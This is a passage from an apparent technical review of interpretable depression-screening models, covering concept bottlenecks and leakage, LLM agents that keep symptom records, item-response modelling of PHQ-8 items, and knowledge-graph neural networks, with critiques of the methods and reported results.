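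| Trained on | Tested on | Pattern count | Scores | Vectors | PHQ9Plus | Unconstrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRT | TRT | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| TRT | eRisk | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| TRT | RSDD | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| RSDD | RSDD | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| RSDD | eRisk | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| RSDD | TRT | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
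| eRisk | eRisk | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| eRisk | RSDD | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| eRisk | TRT | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

When trained on TRT, the score model did clearly worse than unconstrained BERT on TRT itself (0.64 vs. 0.82), but better on eRisk (0.41 vs. 0.15) and RSDD (0.35 vs. 0.22). Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the AskReddit controls gave BERT a shortcut. A network can separate the two groups by the topics and style of their forums, but this stops working when the controls come from somewhere else.

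Training on TRT favors the score model. When trained on RSDD instead, it was no better than BERT on either of the other sets. The striking result on eRisk after training on TRT also partly reflects where the models drew the line between depressed and not depressed. AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random depressed user above a random control, doesn't depend on that line, and on eRisk it was almost the same for both models, at 0.85 for the score model and 0.84 for BERT. This suggests that BERT's F1 was low there because its cut-off did not carry over from TRT. On RSDD, the score model was also better at ranking users, with an AUC of 0.78 against BERT's 0.66.

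PHQ9Plus differs from the score model only in having one unconstrained number per post. Its F1 fell from 0.35 on TRT to 0.21 on RSDD, and its AUC fell to 0.59, below BERT's, so that one number was enough to bring the shortcut back. Counting phrases did as well as the score model on RSDD and nearly as well on eRisk. Much of the score model's advantage in these two tests therefore came from using only symptom language, and the neural classifiers added little.

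(The symptom models also beat GPT-3, a large language model of the time, on every transfer. GPT-3 saw only a few examples and far fewer posts per user, so the comparison says little about current systems.)

Koh and colleagues found a similar benefit with birds. They pasted photos of each species onto one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the test birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%.

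These experiments are good evidence that a bottleneck can weaken shortcuts, but they don't establish what the symptom scores measure. If a "sleep" score responded to the general tone of people in distress, it would also transfer from one forum to another, because the tone would. An explanation that named sleep would then be wrong, even though the model had become more robust.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested more directly which symptom scores the model used, by removing them. F1 fell by 0.17 without the self-harm score, by 0.13 without either fatigue or loss of interest, and by only 0.04 without sleep. The classifiers agreed least with the annotators on loss of interest, so the model relied heavily on one of its least reliable scores.

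In the other analysis, they deleted one eRisk user's posts one at a time and ranked them by how far the depression score fell. For the score model, the two most influential posts were about low mood, poor self-esteem and being "tired of living this life". For BERT and PHQ9Plus, they were about loneliness, boredom and fear of life after college. Every model had classified the user correctly with high confidence. Because the ranking comes from deletion, it identifies posts that the predictions depended on, but it covers only one person.

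### Information hidden inside a score

A symptom score can carry information unrelated to the symptom, which is called leakage. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found a simple way to detect it. They trained knee X-ray models with only one of the ten features in the bottleneck and compared them with an "oracle" that predicted severity from the radiologists' true value for that feature. A model that passes on only its estimate of the feature should do about as well as the oracle, or slightly worse.

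When the models used only one feature, the oracle's error was 0.80, independent training gave 0.79 and sequential training gave 0.75. Joint training gave 0.44, close to the 0.42 that a joint model reached with all ten features, so a single number labelled as a clinical feature was carrying most of the network's information about the knee. When each of the ten features was used alone, the joint models' errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50 and the oracle's from 0.59 to 0.80.

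Symptom scores can carry a hidden signal because they are continuous. For example, in a depression model that learns jointly from self-reported diagnoses, training could add 0.02 to the sleep score of every user who has written "diagnosed", and $f$ could learn to pick up that small difference. A clinician who sees a sleep score of 1.43 will read it as a mild sleep problem. If she corrects it to 0, she also deletes the hidden signal, and the prediction changes for a reason unrelated to sleep.

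How much a model gains from leakage depends on what it has to predict. A PHQ-8 total is by definition the sum of its items, so accurate item scores are enough to predict it, and a fixed sum cannot decode extra information hidden in the decimals of those scores. But nine symptoms don't determine who reports having a diagnosis on Reddit, so any additional information that leaks through the symptom scores will improve accuracy.

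Nguyen and colleagues froze the symptom classifiers, so training on the depression labels cannot add such information to the scores. It is less clear that the vectors version avoids leakage, because a classifier's hidden layer can retain many details of a post that its final score discards. That version scored 0.77 on TRT, compared with 0.64 for the scores version. The difference could come from finer detail about symptoms, from leakage, or from both.

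Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. Ordinary training requires that the internal score $Z_j$ be good enough to predict concept $C_j$. It never requires that $Z_j$ contain nothing else. The missing condition is

$$I(Z_j;X\mid C_j)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity tells us about another. In words, once we know the true value of the concept, the score should tell us nothing more about the input $X$.

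They tested this on images whose underlying factors were all known, and left some factors out of the concept list. In MPI3D, a set of images of simple objects, an ordinary network's internal representation removed 35% of the uncertainty about the omitted factors that mattered to the task, and a standard bottleneck model's removed 28%. The bottleneck model identified the objects' shapes with 99.9% accuracy, while versions that blocked the leak reached only about 25%. Most of its accuracy therefore came from information that its concepts did not contain.

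Researchers have proposed several repairs, and each has a cost:

Margeloiu and colleagues favor independent training as the remedy. Because $f$ learns only from true symptom values, it cannot learn a hidden code. But those values must be available for training, and they exist for E-DAIC but not for most Reddit users.

Another approach rounds each score before passing it to $f$. A PHQ item rounded to 0, 1, 2 or 3 has no decimals that could carry extra information. Two designs that build on this idea reached only 24% accuracy on MPI3D, about what the listed concepts could support.

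Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty to training, which in simplified form gives the loss

$$L=L_{\text{output}}+\beta L_{\text{concepts}}+\gamma\sum_j\left(z_j-t(c_j)\right)^2$$

The target $t(c_j)$ depends only on the concept's true value. For a yes/no concept, it is 3 for yes and −3 for no. Two people who both have insomnia should therefore get the same sleep score, and the penalty grows with any difference between their scores. Raising $\gamma$ cut leakage on MPI3D from 10.7% to 0, but accuracy fell from 92.7% to 24.9%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, even the strongest penalty reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

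Almudévar and colleagues argue that lower accuracy shouldn't count against their method, because the lost accuracy came from information the model was not supposed to use. They are right if the goal is a faithful explanation. But a clinic that wants to miss as few depressed patients as possible may disagree, and would do better to ask which symptoms or circumstances are missing from the list.

Blocking leakage also doesn't ensure that $g$ bases a symptom score on the right evidence. In Margeloiu and colleagues' bird models, gradient-based maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, even after independent training, though they caution that such maps may not suit bottleneck models. A depression model could have the same fault. If it inferred a sleep score from talk of low mood, then rounded the score to a whole number, it would pass every test for leakage.

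### Language models that keep a symptom record

Some newer systems replace the symptom layer with a written record. Several copies of a language model, usually called agents, collect evidence, assess symptoms and check one another's output. The record is much easier to read than a vector. Whether it acts as a bottleneck depends on what other input the agent making the final decision receives.

Chen and Peng (2026), in *HiMA-MDD*, designed a system of this kind for clinical interviews, using the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. It works in five steps:

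1. A program pairs each of the interviewer's questions with the participant's answer.
2. A grounding agent decides which PHQ-8 items each exchange might bear on, and the system assembles a limited bundle of evidence for every item.
3. Four specialist agents score the items from these bundles. One specialist covers mood and interest, for example, and another covers sleep, fatigue and appetite.
4. A verification agent looks for unsupported or conflicting scores and can ask for one round of revision. It then settles the eight final scores.
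5. A fixed rule adds the scores and flags anyone with a total of 10 or more.

No agent can write the total or the screening result directly, so the decision cannot bypass the item scores. A clinician could change an item score and recompute the total by hand. The evidence bundles constrain the item scores less strictly, because in step 4 the verification agent also receives a condensed version of the interview and can change a sleep score based on something outside the sleep bundle.

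Information can also bypass the bundles through descriptions of the participant's voice. Some of the evidence includes these descriptions, which draw on estimates of depression and anxiety from a separate speech model. A general estimate of depression can therefore leak into the score for a single symptom.

Chen and Peng's E-DAIC results for the complete system also include a calibration step. After the agents finish, a separate regression for each item adjusts its score, using the agents' scores and confidence along with features of the audio and the review process. The written record isn't updated, so it might justify a 1 for fatigue when the system's final score is 2. The scores from before calibration are therefore the ones to use when auditing the reasoning.

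*EDA* (Fu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) takes a looser approach to video recordings. Its text agents sort transcript passages under the nine PHQ-9 symptoms and note whether each passage describes a current problem, a past one, a denial or somebody else's experience, but they don't assign scores. The agent that judges the text receives both this record and the original transcript, so it can base its verdict on a sentence that wasn't filed under any symptom.

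A separate branch compares nine behaviors, including long pauses and a lowered head, with recordings of people whose depression labels are known. If the two branches agree, the system returns their answer. If they disagree, a reviewer rereads the original transcript and gives a new judgment with a confidence between 0 and 1. The system accepts that judgment only if it cites the transcript and its confidence is above 0.8. Otherwise it returns the behavioral branch's answer, which doesn't use the symptom record.

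In the three cases that Fu and colleagues present, the reviewer's confidence was 0.70, 0.60 and 0.80, so the final label came from the behavioral comparison each time. In one case, the text review made the sensible clinical observation that the participant's loss of interest concerned a particular video game, but the rule discarded the reviewer's verdict. On D-Vlog, one of their two video collections, the behavioral branch alone was 68.9% accurate when the system could compare each recording with the other labeled ones. The full system was 94.3% accurate.

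Fu and colleagues describe their evidence as inspectable, and a reader can indeed check each quotation and video interval against its source, which makes the record useful for finding mistakes. To learn whether the record also explains the verdict, researchers would have to withhold the transcript from the agent that judges the text and see how often the verdict changes.

### The objection to adding symptoms up

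Both HiMA-MDD and the model by Nerella and Yarra end by adding up symptom scores, and psychologists have long argued about what such a sum means. Chen and Peng cite an objection by Eiko Fried and Randolph Nesse that people with the same total can have different symptoms. One person might score 3 on each of mood, interest, self-worth and concentration, and another might score 3 on each of sleep, fatigue, appetite and psychomotor change. Both total 12, with no symptom in common. There are 6,728 different ways to score exactly 10 on the PHQ-8. A sum also treats every item as equally informative and every step from 0 to 3 as the same size.

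The usual defense is that the items tend to rise and fall together. Their internal consistency in E-DAIC is 0.91 out of a maximum of 1, and Tang and colleagues conclude that one dimension accounts for most of what the items share. But studies of the PHQ-9 disagree about its structure. Some support a single factor, others separate emotional from bodily symptoms, and one finds four groups.

Models that predict individual items offer a reply to Fried and Nesse, since they can report the profile as well as the total. SIGMA, the interview model by Tang and colleagues, goes further and estimates how each item relates to overall severity. It borrows the graded-response model from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. A network first converts the interview into a severity value $\theta$. The probability that the participant scores at least $k$ on item $i$ is then

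$$P(y_i\ge k)=\sigma(a_i\theta-b_{ik}),\qquad k=1,2,3$$

where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability. The discrimination $a_i$ sets how sharply the probability rises with severity. The three thresholds $b_{i1}<b_{i2}<b_{i3}$ set how hard it is to reach each score, and because the model estimates them, the step from 0 to 1 can differ in size from the step from 1 to 2.

At $\theta=0$, roughly average severity, the discrimination drops out and only the threshold matters. Tiredness has a first threshold of −1.03, so the chance of a score of at least 1 is $\sigma(1.03)$, or 0.74. Psychomotor change has a first threshold of 0.88, which gives $\sigma(-0.88)$, or 0.29. The same formula gives the chances at other levels of severity:

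| Item | Discrimination | First threshold | $\theta=-1$ | $\theta=0$ | $\theta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | 1.01 | −1.03 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Loss of interest | 1.33 | −0.04 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Psychomotor change | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |

Many people with mild symptoms report tiredness, so it is a weak indicator of depression severity. Loss of interest separates mild from severe cases better. Tang and colleagues found that each of the four emotional and cognitive items had higher discrimination than any of the four bodily and behavioral items.

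They caution that these numbers describe their model, not the PHQ-8 itself. In an analysis they cite of questionnaire answers, psychomotor change is among the more discriminating items, but in SIGMA it ranks last. They suggest this is because people rarely talk about a symptom that a clinician would normally observe.

The paper goes too far in claiming that the model discovered, without being given it, the order in which symptoms appear as severity rises, with tiredness early and psychomotor change late. The model's thresholds were initialized from how often participants in the training data endorsed each item. Far more E-DAIC participants report tiredness than psychomotor change, so the thresholds already put those two items in that order before training adjusted them.

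How much the symptom profile can vary independently of the total matters more for the explanation than the thresholds do. SIGMA calculates the expected score for each item from $\theta$ and adds the eight results. If $\theta$ is a single number, as Tang and colleagues describe it in their results, all eight expected scores must rise and fall together. Two participants with the same predicted total would then get identical predicted scores on every item, even if one talked only about insomnia and the other only about guilt. The profile would add no information to the total, so Fried and Nesse's objection would still apply. However, the formula in the methods allows $\theta$ to have several dimensions, and the published parameters are for the "first latent factor", so profiles with the same total may be able to differ.

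The graded-response head probably helps accuracy a little. When Tang and colleagues replaced it with eight separate classifiers, CCC fell from 0.762 to 0.743 and RMSE rose from 4.13 to 4.33. Each change is close in size to the variation between random starting points, but both measures got worse for every combination of inputs that included the transcript.

The model is less impressive for screening than its CCC suggests. At the usual cut-off of 10, it found on average about 12 of the 21 test participants who had a positive PHQ-8. Its sensitivity across all 56 test participants was 0.59 and its specificity was 0.90. One reason it missed so many is that its predictions bunch toward the middle. It underestimated true scores of 10 to 19 by more than 2 points on average, enough to push many of these participants below the cut-off.

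The individual symptom scores are less accurate than the total, because errors on different items partly cancel when the model adds them up. SIGMA's average CCC for single items was 0.567. Its rounded scores matched participants' own answers 65% of the time for depressed mood and 36% for tiredness. A clinician who read the profile to avoid the problems of a sum score would therefore be relying on the model's less accurate predictions, and would need to correct the tiredness score more often than not.

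## Graphs of symptoms and clinical knowledge

SIGMA treats the PHQ-8 items as measurements of an underlying severity. A graph can instead represent one symptom directly affecting another. Its nodes may stand for symptoms, and its edges join pairs of nodes. In a knowledge graph, the nodes are concepts and each edge has a named relation, as in "insomnia causes fatigue". (PSAT's ontology is simpler. It groups phrases under PHQ-9 questions but doesn't connect the questions to each other.) If a network computes its score along such edges, a reader might be able to trace the path from a remark about sleep to the final score.

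### Passing messages between symptoms

Graph neural networks work by message passing. Each node starts with a value, and in every round it combines that value with those of its neighbors. Suppose a graph joins poor sleep to fatigue, and fatigue to poor concentration. A post suggests these symptoms with strengths of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Under one simple rule, a node keeps half of its own value and takes the other half from the average of its neighbors:

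$$h_v'=\frac{1}{2}h_v+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u$$

Here $h_v$ is the value of node $v$ and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbors. Fatigue has two neighbors, so its new value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35. Poor sleep falls to 0.55 and poor concentration rises to 0.15.

No edge joins sleep to concentration, so sleep cannot affect concentration in the first round. In the second round, concentration is updated using fatigue, which now includes part of the sleep signal, and rises to 0.25. If the post had contained no sign of poor sleep, concentration would have been 0.14. Information travels one edge per round, so a network with two rounds, or layers, can use paths of at most two edges.

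Real networks pass vectors instead of single numbers, and training determines how they transform and weigh each message, but two features of the example still apply. First, the path from sleep to concentration shows only that information could travel along it. The second calculation, with sleep set to 0, shows how much information actually did. Second, each round makes the nodes' names less accurate descriptions of their values. Of the final 0.25 for poor concentration, only 0.04 comes from what the post suggested about concentration, and the rest comes from fatigue and sleep. This resembles leakage in a symptom bottleneck, except that the mixing is intentional.

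### The network theory of mental disorders

The clinical case for symptom graphs comes from the network theory, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues developed. *A network theory of mental disorders* (Jones, Heeren and McNally, 2017), a commentary on Borsboom's work, contrasts this theory with the usual view, in which a hidden entity such as major depression causes the symptoms and makes them occur together. SIGMA's severity value follows the same statistical pattern as the usual view. In the network theory, the symptoms cause one another and the disorder consists of the symptoms and their interactions, so no hidden entity is needed.

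*A new conception and subsequent taxonomy of clinical psychological problems* gives an example of a chain that runs from chronic stress through depressed mood, self-reproach, insomnia and fatigue to concentration problems. Such chains can form loops. In an example from *Perceived Causal Networks*, poor sleep leads to a loss of pleasure, which leads to feelings of worthlessness, which disturb sleep again. A loop like this could keep a depression going long after the event that triggered it.

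Researchers can estimate symptom networks from data. *The Network Structure of Symptoms of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (Boschloo, van Borkulo and colleagues, 2015) estimated one for 120 symptoms of twelve disorders, using a survey of 34,653 people. The data were cross-sectional, so they show which symptoms go together but not which came first.

The main criticism of symptom networks concerns their causal interpretation. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* points out that Borsboom and colleagues justify this interpretation by appealing to intuition, such as that it makes sense for insomnia to cause fatigue, and that critics may not accept intuition as evidence of causation. Better statistics won't necessarily settle the matter. *A network perspective on suicidal behavior* defends symptom networks but cites a proof that they are statistically equivalent to models with a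 hidden cause, and recommends using the networks to form hypotheses rather than confirm them.

An edge labeled "insomnia causes fatigue" is a hypothesis, even when it comes from patient data. It may be wrong for a particular patient, because the theory allows links to differ from person to person.

### What the edges connect

Four recent screening models show how differently developers use graphs. None of them takes its edges from an estimated symptom network.

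*AttentionDep* (Ibrahimov, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) uses clinical relations between mental health concepts. A path through its graph could in principle supply a reason for a prediction, for example that the post mentions insomnia, insomnia causes fatigue, and fatigue is a symptom of depression. That reason is only as reliable as the relations in it, and it explains the prediction only if the network used those relations.

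Edges can also stand for similarity between texts. *Heterogeneous Subgraph Network with Prompt Learning for Interpretable Depression Detection* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) connects Twitter users through the content of their tweets. *Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping* (Karthiga, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) connects Reddit posts whose vectors are similar. A path in these graphs can show whose writing influenced a prediction, but it contains no clinical reasoning.

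*Interpretable Neuropsychiatric Diagnosis via Concept-Guided Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) builds graphs from brain scans, with edges joining regions whose activity rises and falls together. A path through the graph shows correlated activity but not which region influences which, and a clinician cannot check it by asking the patient.

| Model | Source of the edges | Clinicians' check | Test with a random graph |
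|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahimov and colleagues | an existing data set and GPT-4o-mini, both working from Wikipedia | none reported; annotators merged synonyms | none |
| Chen and colleagues | features of users' tweets and a text-similarity threshold | none reported | none; they removed the graph |
| Karthiga and colleagues | cosine similarity of at least 0.75 between posts | none reported | none; they removed the graph |
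| Wang and colleagues | correlations in each scan; GPT-4.1 proposed the region pairs to examine | experts' choices compared with the model's for two disorders | random region pairs, in the original brain graphs |

### AttentionDep, from Wikipedia to a severity level

AttentionDep estimates whether a Reddit post shows minimal, mild, moderate or severe depression. Ibrahimov and colleagues first built a general knowledge graph:

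1. They started from REBEL, a collection of facts from Wikipedia, which covered mental health too thinly. They added text from 183 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose language model, turn it into 41,676 triplets of the form "insomnia, causes, fatigue".
2. They kept a triplet if at least one of its concepts closely matched a list of mental health topics and a language model judged the relation valid. This left 6,433 triplets.
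3. Human annotators helped merge different wordings of the same concept or relation, such as "causes" and "causeTo". The final graph has 6,371 triplets, 4,098 concepts and 177 kinds of relation.

The language model therefore judged clinical validity. The topic list includes major depressive disorder and antidepressants, but also the insanity defense, Filipino psychology and telephone phobia, so a large part of the graph has little to do with how severe someone's depression is.

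The network then handles each post in five steps:

1. It retrieves the Wikipedia and REBEL sentences most similar to the post and collects their triplets into a small graph for that post.
2. It runs message passing on this small graph with GINE layers, a type of graph layer in which each message combines the neighbor's vector with a vector for the relation. "Causes" and "treats" can therefore send different messages.
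3. It converts the post's words into vectors, adds context from the surrounding words, and combines each pair of adjacent words into a further vector, so that "pretending happy" can mean something that neither word means alone.
4. Cross-attention combines the word pairs with the concepts in the small graph.
5. The network averages the results and assigns a probability to each severity level.

The training targets take account of the order of the levels. With true level $y$ and penalty scale $\beta$, the target for level $j$ is

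$$\rho_j=\frac{\exp(-\beta|y-j|)}{\sum_{k=0}^{3}\exp(-\beta|y-k|)}$$

This gives severity levels near the true one more credit than distant ones. At the reported scale of 4.5, however, the target for a mild post is 0.978 for mild, 0.011 each for minimal and moderate, and 0.0001 for severe, so the method differs little from ordinary classification.

On the data with four severity levels, the best setting used a single GINE layer, so each concept received information only from its direct neighbors. Passing information from insomnia through fatigue to poor concentration would have taken two layers.

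#### A mismatch in the attention formula

The cross-attention formula has a problem that affects the explanations. Ibrahimov and colleagues take the queries from the word pairs, the keys from the graph's concepts, and the values from the word pairs again. With $n$ word pairs, $m$ concepts and vectors of length $d$, the calculation is

$$\underbrace{\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)}_{n\times m}\;\underbrace{V}_{n\times d}$$

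The multiplication requires $V$ to have $m$ rows, one for each concept, but $V$ has $n$, one for each word pair. For example, a post of 41 words has 40 word pairs. If its graph has 12 concepts, the formula requires multiplying a 40 × 12 matrix by one with 40 rows, which is impossible. The shapes match only if the post has as many word pairs as its graph has concepts.

Padding both lists to the same length would let the program run, but the weight for the third concept would then apply to the third word pair in the post, even if the two were unrelated. If the values instead come from the concepts, as they usually do in cross-attention, the shapes agree and each row shows the weight of each concept for one word pair. As in PSAT's written description, however, such weights could not rank one word pair above another. AttentionDep's heat maps do rank word pairs, but the paper gives no formula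 for calculating each pair's importance from the matrix.

#### How much the graph adds

Ibrahimov and colleagues ran each version of the model five times. They report graded F1, which counts an underestimate of severity as a false negative and an overestimate as a false positive.

| Version | Four severity levels | Three levels | Depressed or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.741 | 0.773 | 0.880 |
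| Words and word pairs | 0.760 | 0.788 | 0.887 |
| Words, word pairs and graph, concatenated | 0.764 | 0.793 | 0.895 |
| Words, word pairs and graph, with cross-attention | 0.795 | 0.805 | 0.919 |

On four levels, concatenating the graph to the words and word pairs added only 0.005, less than the typical variation between runs. Cross-attention added another 0.031. Both versions used the same triplets, so the larger gain came from the method of combining them with the text. The extra attention layer also adds parameters, so it might have helped even if the triplets had been nonsense.

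The only evidence for the explanations is a few posts with highlighted words. In the moderate example, "abusive relationship" receives more weight than either word alone, and in the severe example "diagnosed anxiety" stands out. An abusive relationship may well contribute to depression, but neither phrase names one of its nine symptoms. The second phrase may also reflect how people with a diagnosis write about it. Ibrahimov and colleagues didn't delete the highlighted phrases to see whether the prediction changed. They also showed no triplets or paths, so readers of these explanations don't see the knowledge graph.

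### Edges between similar texts

The network by Chen and colleagues starts from a clinical questionnaire, the 20-item Self-Rating Depression Scale. They rewrote its items with a blank, as in "I ___ feel down hearted and blue", and had a language model fill the blank with "rarely", "sometimes", "often" or "always" based on a user's tweets. Each answer is worth 1 to 4 points, with the scoring reversed for positive items.

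The program then discards the names of the symptoms. It adds up the points separately for each of the four answer words, and only these four totals enter the graph. "Rarely" feeling sad, worth 1 point, and "rarely" feeling hopeful, worth 4, go into the same total. The graph can therefore weight a user's questionnaire answers in general, but not individual symptoms such as insomnia or hopelessness.

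Other nodes represent a summary of the tweets, their topics, the people and things they mention, and behavior such as posting times. Shared topics or mentions connect users. One attention mechanism weighs each user's nodes, and another weighs users against one another.

On 5,285 users, the full model had an F1 of 0.950. Without the graph of features it fell to 0.840, and without the questionnaire answers to 0.922. These answers are supposed to make the model interpretable, but the published counts point the wrong way:

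| Item | Answer | Users labeled depressed (of 2,522) | Controls (of 2,763) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feel down-hearted and blue | rarely | 2,239 | 9 |
| Feel down-hearted and blue | often | 22 | 2,386 |
| Have trouble sleeping at night | rarely | 2,304 | 448 |
| Have trouble sleeping at night | often | 5 | 1,757 |

According to the model, 89% of the depressed users rarely felt low, while 86% of the controls often did. All five items that Chen and colleagues report show this reversal. The counts add up to the correct group sizes, so swapped column headings are an unlikely cause. Chen and colleagues take the large difference between the groups as confirmation that the method captures symptoms. The difference does help the classifier, which can learn that "rarely sad" signals depression as easily as it can learn the opposite. But a clinician who read these answers as an explanation would conclude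 that most of the depressed users sleep well and are seldom sad.

Karthiga and colleagues build a graph of Reddit posts, with no symptom items. They encode each post with RoBERTa and link posts by different users if their cosine similarity is at least 0.75. Two graph attention layers then combine information from each post and its neighbors. The training labels separate "suicide" from "non-suicide" posts, mainly by the community they appeared in. The researchers renamed these groups "at-risk" and "control" for depression.

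The graph is very dense. At the reported density of 15% to 20%, an average post among the 162,452 used for training would have at least 24,000 neighbors. Even if the program builds a separate graph for each batch of 1,024 posts, as one passage suggests, an average post would still have at least 150 neighbors, too many for a clinician to read through.

In one of the paper's examples, the text encoder gave a high risk score to the post "Nothing matters anymore, I'm broken inside", but the score fell when the graph joined it to posts about sharing music and entertainment. Karthiga and colleagues present this as the correction of a false alarm. They describe the neighbors as part of the user's own context, but the edges, as constructed, link posts by different people. An accurate explanation for the lower score would be that strangers with similar wording were writing about music. The researchers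 acknowledge that the edges reflect general regularities of language, not "clinically-relevant relational structures".

For explanations, they added SHAP, which assigns high importance to words such as "hopeless", "exhausted" and "nothing". To test the SHAP values, they deleted the 1, 3, 5 or 10 words with the highest values and found that the fall in the model's confidence correlated at 0.89 with the sum of the deleted words' values. Of the four papers, only this one reports a deletion test of its explanations. However, removing more words tends to increase both quantities, so part of the correlation is automatic. Deleting the same number of random words would have given a useful comparison.

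The SHAP test concerns words, so it does not show whether the graph's attention weights are faithful. To support the weights, Karthiga and colleagues report that posts with high mutual attention have similar SHAP patterns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.73. But the graph joins only posts that already resemble each other, so their SHAP patterns would probably be similar even if the weights had little effect.

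The size of the graph's contribution is uncertain. Adding the graph to RoBERTa raises F1 from 0.78 to 0.86 in the results section, but from 0.813 to 0.867 in the conclusion. The error counts also conflict, with 3,071 errors in the confusion matrix but only 135 in the analysis of borderline and confident predictions on the same test set.

### Concepts in a brain graph

Wang and colleagues tested their model, ConceptNeuro, on anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), oppositional defiant disorder and conduct disorder. It doesn't cover depression. The larger of their two data sets has scans of 7,844 children aged 9 to 11, taken while the children were at rest.

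GPT-4.1 proposes concepts such as "reduced connectivity between amygdala and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex", guided by terms from brain-imaging research. A program matches them to regions on a brain atlas and keeps those with the strongest average connections. Message passing then produces one vector $h_c$ for concept $c$'s part of the brain graph and another, $z$, for the whole graph. The concept's score is their dot product, $s_c=z^{\top}h_c$. This measures how well the two vectors match, so a high score for "reduced connectivity" doesn't mean the child's connectivity is reduced.

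The scores then go to the classifier, but so does the whole-brain vector:

$$o=\sigma(Ws+W_z z+b)$$

The term $W_z z$ bypasses the scores, although the paper describes them as a bottleneck. Training encourages this bypass, because a penalty pushes the concept weights $W$ towards 0 but doesn't apply to $W_z$.

Adding the concepts improved accuracy for every disorder and every type of graph network. On the larger data set, where the model only has to decide whether a child has the disorder, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 6 percentage points. With one common type of network, it rose from 61.2% to 65.8% for anxiety and from 70.1% to 76.1% for OCD. On the smaller set, where the model has to predict a symptom count from 0 to 10, the gains were 4.9 to 12.4 points, but accuracy never exceeded 56.4%. Clinical and imaging experts also selected the concepts they considered important. For anxiety, the experts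 and the model shared two of their top three concepts and seven of their top ten. For OCD, they shared one of three and eight of ten. Overlap in the top ten can be high by chance if the list of concepts is short. Two random selections of ten from 20 concepts would share five on average. Agreement with experts also shows only that the model's ranking is plausible, since the model could rank a sensible concept highly and still rely on $W_z z$.

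ConceptNeuro is the only one of the four models tested against random content. When Wang and colleagues replaced the proposed concepts with random ones, accuracy fell close to chance. That drop is hard to reconcile with the published formula. On the larger data set, the same networks reached 57% to 73% accuracy without concepts, and the term $W_z z$ should have let the model with random concepts do about as well. Either the random concepts disrupted training or the tested network differs from the published equation. In both cases, the drop overstates how much the concepts' clinical content contributes.

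### Replacing the graph with a random one

Removing a graph, as Chen and Karthiga and their colleagues did, simultaneously removes its relations, the information in its nodes and the network layers that process them. Replacing the graph with a random one isolates the effect of the relations, because the nodes and layers stay the same.

*The Mechanism Matters* (2026), a study of knowledge graphs in reinforcement learning, describes a careful way to scramble a graph. A program repeatedly picks two triplets and swaps their last concepts. For example, "insomnia, causes, fatigue" and "hallucination, symptom of, schizophrenia" would become "insomnia, causes, schizophrenia" and "hallucination, symptom of, fatigue". Each concept keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing links, and each relation appears as often as before, but most of the statements become false.

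Studies in other fields suggest that the effect of randomizing a graph's edges is hard to predict. *Are Message Passing Neural Networks Really Helpful for Knowledge Graph Completion?* (2022) tested networks that fill in missing facts and found that they performed about as well when messages traveled along random edges. In *Interpretable Perturbation Modeling Through Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2025), by contrast, shuffling the edges lowered the model's score from 0.708 to 0.537, below models with no graph. Randomizing the vectors of most nodes instead lowered it to 0.572, so that model needed both the relations and the content of the nodes. *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (2026) gave real and shuffled graphs to language models, and for one of them, whether the real or the shuffled graph worked better depended on the measure.

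*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020) comes closest to testing explanations. The researchers took models trained to answer commonsense questions with a real knowledge graph and altered every edge in the graph. Some models kept most of their accuracy. If a model answers equally well after an edge is changed, an explanation that cites that edge is doubtful.

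Retraining AttentionDep on shuffled triplets would show whether true relations improve its accuracy. If graded F1 stayed near 0.795, the gain would have come from the extra layer or from the vocabulary in the nodes, since even a scrambled graph contains words such as "insomnia" and "fatigue". Shuffling the triplets after training would show whether the model uses the relations. If its prediction for a post about sleepless nights stayed the same when "insomnia, causes, fatigue" became "insomnia, causes, schizophrenia", the original triplet could not be the reason for that prediction.

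## Counterfactual explanations a clinician can check

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the input, or in the symptom scores, that would alter a model's output, such as "with a sleep score of 0 instead of 1, this screen would be negative". The model itself usually stays the same, unlike in a test that shuffles a knowledge graph to change the model's background knowledge. Anyone with access to the model can check the explanation by making the stated change and running the model again.

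### Three requirements

A counterfactual must change the model's output, it should change the case as little as possible, and the altered case should describe a patient who could exist. *LLM-based feature selection and counterfactual explanations applied to functional connectivity analysis*, a paper on schizophrenia, describes how these requirements developed. Early researchers looked for the smallest change that would produce a desired output. Later researchers wanted several different counterfactuals for each case, because a single one can mislead. They also added rules to keep the changes feasible and consistent with known causes. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* names realism as the main difficulty.

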